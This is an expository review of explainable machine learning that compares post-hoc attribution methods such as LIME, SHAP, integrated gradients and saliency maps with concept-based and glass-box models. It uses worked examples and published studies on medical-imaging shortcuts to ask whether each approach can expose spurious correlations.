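# Concept-Based and Glass-Box Explanations Compared with Post-Hoc Explanations of Black-Box Models

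## What is being compared, and what makes an explanation spurious?

Explainable machine learning is the study of how people can find out why a trained model produces its outputs. Some researchers train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain its behaviour. Others train only models whose workings a person can read directly. One reason to want an explanation is to catch a model that gets right answers for the wrong reasons, and it is not obvious which approach does that better.

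In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a neural network that grades knee X-rays for arthritis, shortly before a hospital starts using it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. If, for example, the hospital that uses this tag treats the worst knees, the tag predicts severe arthritis in the training data and in any test data from the same hospitals. At a hospital with different tags, or none, the grades become unreliable. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

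The engineer is fictional, but the conditions for her problem exist in real data. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network to identify which clinical centre a knee X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' outcomes also differed between the centres. A network trained to predict outcomes could therefore use the centre as a shortcut, though these findings don't show that it would.

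The evidence is stronger for chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking the images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

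The team then resampled the training data so that only the disease rates changed. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the two training hospitals and the worse it did on Indiana's. With equal rates at the two hospitals, it scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. With nearly all the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

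### When the explanation arises, and what it is made of

A black-box model is one that people cannot follow from input to output. Sometimes the model is secret, as when a company sells predictions but does not release the model. Often it is too large to follow. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, too many for a person to trace how it reached a conclusion about a lung. A glass-box model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple or structured enough that a person can read its actual computation.

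A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A concept is a property that people in a domain already name and use, such as "bone spur" in radiology. A concept-based explanation is stated in concepts instead of raw inputs such as pixels.

The terms "concept-based", "glass-box" and "post-hoc" describe two separate choices, so they don't divide methods into two opposing groups. An explanation can be produced after training or built into the model, and it can be expressed in raw features or in concepts. All four combinations are possible, and each has at least one well-known method.

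| | Raw features | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **After training** | SHAP | TCAV |
| **Built into the model** | Additive model | Concept bottleneck model (CBM) |

SHAP, a feature attribution method, gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to one prediction. For the knee network, the result would be a map of the X-ray with the influential patches highlighted. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much the network's predictions depend on each concept the user defines. The engineer could test "bone spur". She could also test "hospital tag", but only if she had already thought of it.

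An additive model computes its output as a sum in which every term depends on a single input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here b is a constant, and a person can plot each f as a curve to see what any value of that input adds to the score. This works much better for a table of measurements, such as the patient's age and the width of the gap between the bones, than for an image, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel is meaningless. If the table has a column for the hospital, a person can also see the hospital's effect on the score.

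A CBM first uses the image to predict a set of concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then predicts the grade from those concepts. The reader can see which concept scores led to the grade, but this structure alone does not guarantee that the "bone spur" score is based on the bone in the image.

Comparisons can easily confound whether an explanation is built into the model with the vocabulary it uses. If a CBM helps radiologists more than a SHAP map does, the reason might be the built-in structure or just the medical vocabulary. A fair test of either would hold the other fixed.

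Some methods fall between the two categories. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept bottleneck to a trained network. Like TCAV, it leaves the network's original layers unchanged, but the new model's predictions pass through the concepts, as they do in an ordinary CBM.

The distinction is blurry for simpler models too. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, gives the example of linear regression, which most people consider readable by design. Multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the feature's Shapley value, which is the quantity SHAP computes for black boxes. Reading a linear model and explaining it afterwards can therefore give the same result. The two approaches diverge as models grow more complex, and the debate is about those more complex models.

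Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models should replace black boxes with post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives different weights to different words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the output until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the network's reasoning. A model therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table only if the part people read is the computation that produces the output.

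### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, even when the model is wrong, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, writes a sentence justifying each decision. These sentences will sound human, but nothing ensures that they describe how the model reached its decision.

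People also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because they would need to know already how the model reasoned. They can only report whether the explanation convinces them. Even a measured benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted words would indicate a correct answer, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached it.

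They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation that approximates the model's reasoning leaves something out, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This correction is sensible and applies to any summary of a complicated model. For the knee network, though, it is enough for now to ask the cruder question of whether the explanation shows the tag if and only if the network uses it.

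"Spurious explanation" has two meanings that people often confuse. The explanation may be wrong about what the model does, or it may correctly reveal a fault in the model, which relies on a feature with no real bearing on the task. Either fault can occur with or without the other, which gives four cases, illustrated here for an engineer looking at a map of the regions that supposedly influenced the grade.

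| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** (grades from the joint) | The map highlights the joint. She trusts the model, correctly. | The map highlights the tag. She rejects a good model. |
| **Shortcut model** (grades from the tag) | The map highlights the tag. She rejects or repairs the model, correctly. | The map highlights the joint. She approves a model that will fail at other hospitals. |

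When a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map is the best result because it exposes the problem, even though it looks bad. A map can also raise a false alarm about a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues found feature attributions highlighting a tag on models that did not rely on it. This mistake wastes time and may lead people to reject a useful model. But the alarm also gives them a reason to check, which they can easily do here by covering the tag and seeing whether the grade changes.

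A plausible map of a shortcut model gives the engineer no reason to check further, because it highlights the joint, as she expected. Her test scores won't reveal the shortcut either if the test images come from the same hospitals, as in the pneumonia study, where the model scored 0.931. She is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because without one she might have stayed uneasy and asked for images from elsewhere. An unfaithful map that looked like static would do less harm, since she would probably ignore it.

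Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point using the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". The same concern now arises with language models, which write fluent justifications on request. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations.

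Each map appears twice in the table. A map that highlights the joint may come from a sound model faithfully explained or from a shortcut model unfaithfully explained, and a map that highlights the tag is just as ambiguous. The engineer cannot tell which from the map alone. She needs independent evidence about the method that produced it, or a model for which the question of faithfulness hardly arises because the explanation is the computation.

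The vocabulary of an explanation also matters. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that read medical images with parts of the image masked, warns that in eye photographs a network may use the correct region but not the correct feature within it. A heat map of that network could accurately show where the evidence is without showing what it is. Concept-based explanations are an attempt to identify the feature itself.

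### Deciding that a signal is spurious

Even if a faithful explanation shows the engineer that the network relies on the tag, she still has to know that it shouldn't. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as input features that encode the output but have "no meaningful connection" to the process that generated the data for the task. In their example, a network estimates age from X-rays of the hand. A hospital tag on the image has no clinical relevance to the patient's age, so it is a spurious signal if it encodes the label.

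A computer can check only part of the definition. Counting shows whether the tag predicts the label, and pasting the tag onto other images and watching the predictions shows whether the model uses it. Deciding whether the tag has a meaningful connection to arthritis takes knowledge of knees and hospitals that is in neither the network's weights nor the dataset. Adebayo and colleagues are explicit that this verdict ultimately requires domain expertise. Nobody can therefore reach it from the model alone, however good the explanation method. The same holds for glass-box models. An additive model with a term for the hospital displays that term perfectly, but a person still has to recognize that the term is spurious.

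Experts may disagree, because "meaningful connection" covers several ideas. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% used this definition. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does social or ethical harm (28%), or wouldn't be used by a human doing the task (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data.

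The hospital tag is an easy case because it fails nearly all of these tests. A harder case is a bone texture that no radiologist has ever used but that predicts arthritis at every hospital. It would fail the test of human-likeness but pass the test of generalization, and rejecting it might mean losing a discovery.

Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition, and a network may learn to detect the tube. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, lists chest tubes among its examples and defines shortcuts as non-causal, task-irrelevant signals that become unstable when the data change. The tube fits that definition poorly because it is there as a result of the disease, and Zech and colleagues point out that models exploiting common medical practice may even generalize well. Relying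 on the tube is a problem in an emergency department, where the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have one yet, but it might be acceptable for sorting old images in an archive. Whether the signal is acceptable therefore depends on the model's intended use, which isn't recorded in the model.

Even experts can miss a shortcut when the label is medically plausible. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, but they relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. When the team tried to remove these cues, the models used others. The shortcut was easy to recognize because a knee X-ray plainly can't show whether someone avoids beans. If the label had been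 medically reasonable, such as how fast arthritis would worsen, the same cues could have been mistaken for a real finding.

To reject a cue as spurious, an expert must also be able to recognize it. That is easy with a tag in the corner of an X-ray. But when Zech and colleagues divided images from the NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the clues may include subtle differences in image processing or file compression, which are spread across the image. An accurate heatmap for a network that used such clues could highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would see nothing wrong with it.

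## How do post-hoc explanations work, and when do they misreport the model?

Most post-hoc explanations of single predictions are feature attributions. Most feature attribution methods work by changing the input, seeing how the output changes, and dividing the credit among the features. They differ in what they change and how they divide the credit, and these choices affect how prominently the hospital tag appears in an explanation of the engineer's knee network.

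Suppose for simplicity that only two features of a patient's X-ray affect the network's output, the tag and a sign of arthritis in the bone. The output is a probability of severe arthritis. The engineer can blank out either feature, or both, and run the network again, which gives four outputs in total.

| | Bone sign missing | Bone sign present |
|---|---|---|
| **Tag missing** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Tag present** | 0.70 | 0.80 |

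The real image has both features, so the network's answer for this patient is 0.80.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It approximates the black box around one input with a model simple enough to read. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the black box on every copy, and fits a linear model to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The fit minimizes

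Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original it keeps, f is the black box, and g is the linear model. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the user limits how many of them can be non-zero.

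With a large σ, the four outputs in the table have about equal weight, and the fitted coefficients are 0.55 for the tag and 0.15 for the bone sign. With a very small σ, the copy that lacks both features has almost no weight, and the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.10. The difference is harmless here but can be serious for a model whose output curves sharply near the input, and the method provides no way to determine the right σ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to noise from the random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

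LIME has revealed real shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" plainly has nothing to do with atheism, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class.

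The same paper describes two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why, because the tone is in every patch. If the model is highly non-linear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and SHAP

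Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players. The method adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known, and there are M features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

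where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The knee network has two features and therefore two orders.

| Order | Tag adds | Bone sign adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Bone sign first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.15** |

The scores add up to 0.70, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither. Researchers call this property completeness.

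Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on Shapley values. Calculating these exactly soon becomes impractical because M features have 2ᴹ possible subsets, so their Kernel SHAP method estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. They also proved that only one way of assigning the scores satisfies three reasonable conditions. The scores must add up correctly, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

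But the proof takes v as given. Most models can't accept an input with a missing feature, so someone has to decide how to fill it in. One option is to use values from random patients. Another is to use values from patients who resemble this one in the known features.

Suppose the hospital with the tag treats the worst knees, so that most patients with the bone sign also have the tag. If the engineer fills in the missing tag from similar patients, the "bone sign only" case will usually get a tag, and its average output might rise from 0.30 to 0.60. For simplicity, the other three outputs stay the same. The tag still adds 0.60 when it comes first, but it adds only 0.20 when it comes second, so its score falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The bone sign's score doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. The network, the patient and the X-ray haven't changed, but the shortcut now looks only slightly more important than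 the medical evidence.

In a more extreme case, the network ignores the bone and outputs 0.80 whenever it detects the tag. Every patient with the bone sign also has the tag. If the output is 0.10 when neither feature is known, filling in missing features from similar patients gives 0.80 when the tag, the bone sign or both are known. Each feature gets a score of 0.35, so the bone sign gets half the credit even though the network does not use it.

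Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by filling in missing features according to their correlations with the known ones. They offer independence between features as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation, so two analysts can both report "SHAP values" and mean different things. Filling in features at random, ignoring those correlations, is better for finding shortcuts because a feature the network ignores then always gets zero. However, it also tests the network on combinations of features that real patients rarely have, where it may behave erratically.

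### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a neural network, the quickest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Software computes it for all pixels at once, and an image of the result is called a saliency map.

Gradients miss an input's effect when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0. Similarly, if a hospital tag has already made a network certain, the gradient at the tag could be almost zero.

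Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients are complete, like Shapley values.

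The baseline has the same role here as the fill-in does for SHAP. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so each of those pixels gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, but many images may meet that condition.

Two complete methods can also divide the credit differently. For a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They had argued that integrated gradients are the only method in their class that meets certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom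 and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the result with different sets of axioms. Even a correct uniqueness theorem only identifies the method that fits the chosen axioms, and doesn't show that those axioms suit the user's question.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

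Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks were random, but the pixels' ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost immediately.

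In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The team also ran a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. Viewers expect to see the object's outline, which helps explain why they find such maps convincing. On a knee X-ray, a method that behaves like an edge detector would outline the joint, and probably the tag as well, regardless of which one the network used.

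Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using these tests to rank methods. Any map that changes a lot scores well on them, and pure noise changes a lot. They proved that uninformative random maps get nearly the best possible score on a common measure of similarity, so gradients may score well partly because they are noisy.

Binder and colleagues also object that some properties of the network survive the randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the outputs still correlated with the original outputs after the team randomized a single layer, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. When the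 team instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

The choice of task also matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test that combines several objects in one picture and that guided backpropagation passes.

Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They argue persuasively against using the tests to rank explanation methods, and their criticism means that passing a test proves little. Their argument about layers left intact is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's failure is most worrying in that case. A user would need strong separate evidence before relying on a map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one.

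### Methods that contradict each other

A user who distrusts one explanation method can run several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down, rather than the raw scores, which are on different scales.

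The researchers turned these criteria into measurements and compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it to predict whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). On news articles, two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

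Post-hoc methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a gradient and a Shapley value can rank features differently because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, while the Shapley value describes a comparison with a baseline. The user still needs to know which ranking is relevant to their decision.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were general views about a method, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve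 them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Choosing explanations by intuition is a particularly bad way to find shortcuts, because it favours a map that highlights the joint over one that highlights the tag.

Agreement between two post-hoc methods isn't strong evidence that their explanations are accurate. The methods may agree because the model is simple near the input or because they share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something a developer can adjust during training, which makes agreement less useful as independent confirmation.

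### What attributions cannot tell anyone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one common kind of question, no method in a large class can fix the problem found in the experiments above.

The question is how the model's output behaves when one feature moves a little from its present value. For example, a user may want to know whether the output changes at all, given only the attribution. The theorem measures how often the user is right in the worst case, both for models that are flat near the input and for models that aren't. It concludes that

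specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a change when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting no change when there is none. A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, which reaches this limit.

The result needs three assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
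- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough when the local behaviour is also made of straight-line pieces.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose two models both output 0.5 at the input, but model A is flat there and model B climbs steeply. If we change each model far from the input so that its average over the baseline is also 0.5, both get a score of zero. If we make the average 0.2 instead, both get 0.3. Any score is compatible with either behaviour, so the user cannot tell from the score which model she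 has. For several features, it is enough to consider models that depend on only one of them, because linearity then reduces the problem to the single-feature case.

A feature can therefore score zero even when small changes to it affect the output, and it can have a positive score even when raising it does not raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that these errors also occur in simple functions and trained networks, not just in awkward models that real training might never produce. They proved that for the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but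 every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the tests treated single pixels as features and changed each by at most a tenth of its range. A hospital tag covers many pixels, so a method could fail these tests and still highlight the tag.

Grouping features may also help in theory. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups avoids the failure. For example, if a network responds only when both letters of a two-letter tag are present, any split of the credit between the letters is arbitrary, but scoring the whole tag requires no split.

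### Asking a narrower question

Defenders of attribution can reply that the methods accurately report the quantities they compute. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between one output and an average output. Users often read it as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed, which is a different quantity.

The two coincide if the engineer picks a baseline identical to her X-ray except that the tag is missing, because completeness then makes the tag's score equal the exact change in the output. But this is the same as covering the tag and running the network again, and she had to suspect the tag first. It remains open whether attributions can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects.

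Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, and they give a procedure with a guarantee. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability at least

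1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detection takes roughly 20,000 queries by the paper's estimate, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. So the guarantee is practical only for a short list of suspected features. Plain gradients also have a guarantee, but only for sufficiently small changes.

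Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the analysis to more methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the user knows the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or its tree is shallow. They conjecture that useful explanations of this kind exist for every input only if the model is already simple.

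This is a problem for post-hoc explanation, because people mostly want it for models that are not simple. A possible remedy is to supply a proven limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation. Without a check like this, the recipient also has to trust whoever supplied the model, because a model can be made to produce innocent-looking explanations, as Günther and colleagues note.

### Measuring faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

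If no explanation method is faithful for every model, researchers can instead measure how faithful each one is in a given case. Recent work shows that these measurements have the same weakness as the methods.

The most popular tests for images are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and checks how quickly the network's score falls. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Both need a replacement for missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that how the deletion test ranked the methods depended heavily on this replacement. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Integrated gradients are among the best methods if zeros replace the pixels, while plain gradients are among the best if the test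 adds random noise instead.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The replacements that removed information best also tended to produce the images furthest from that data. Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement from the network itself, which improves this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods always pass, because their scores add up by definition. SHAP would pass with either way of filling in the tag, even though the two ways give different scores.

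Even with an agreed replacement, reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved this for three common tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted features alone preserve the output, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them lowers it. Suppose the hospital prints its tag in two corners and the knee network reacts the same way to one tag as to both. One explanation highlights the left tag, and another highlights the bone sign.

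| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Left tag | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Bone sign | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The full output is 0.80. The left tag is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves most of that output. The bone sign is better by comprehensiveness, because removing the left tag doesn't change the output while the right tag remains. An engineer who tested only comprehensiveness would prefer the explanation that omits the shortcut.

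Shanklin and colleagues think that "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which changes to the input matter and how to combine the results, and that these choices must depend on what the explanation is for. So in their view, no single one of these tests has to be the correct one. Their example is consumer credit. American lenders who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and one bank has proposed choosing those reasons by a Shapley-based score. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose and format of the notice justify some of the choices in that procedure but not others.

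Developers of alternatives judge post-hoc explanations more harshly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients fail because they describe the effects of smaller changes than people care about, and that methods that remove parts of the input fail because they create unnatural inputs. Its authors have an interest in this conclusion because they are promoting models with built-in explanations, but the evidence from images supports both criticisms.

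A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 internal features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model. SHAP scores had a modest correlation with how much each feature mattered, 0.26 in a linear setup and 0.28 with a neural network. They were nearly useless for predicting whether a feature would push the output up or down, with a correlation of −0.05 in the linear setup, indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's weights, which anyone can read without an explanation method, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41.

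## Can post-hoc explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

The engineer can test the hospital tag only if she already suspects it. But post-hoc explanations have helped expose shortcuts in real models, and researchers often cite two of these cases as evidence that the methods work. The strength of this evidence depends on what the investigators suspected beforehand and what other checks they made.

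### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing a face.

The best-known machine version also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. Their test scores for horses were almost equal, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

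The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model until every pixel has a share of it. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, while the network's confidence hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

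Nobody had noticed the tag before, but the group had good reason to look outside the horse. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, set out to measure how much the two classifiers relied on an object's surroundings, which researchers had wondered about since the PASCAL VOC competitions. It found, for example, that the Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mainly by the water below them. The group also had a second classifier for comparison, and the bright spot was in an empty corner, where it was easy to distinguish from the horse. The same approach could reveal a hospital tag, but it would be much less likely to reveal a shortcut inside the knee joint.

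A heatmap can also raise suspicion by leaving something out. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers then looked at the games and saw that the network nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

Their most impressive find came from sorting heatmaps by computer. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), makes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For horses it produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. For aeroplanes, one group of maps from the neural network highlighted the edges of the image. The network accepts only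 square images, so software had padded the photographs, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

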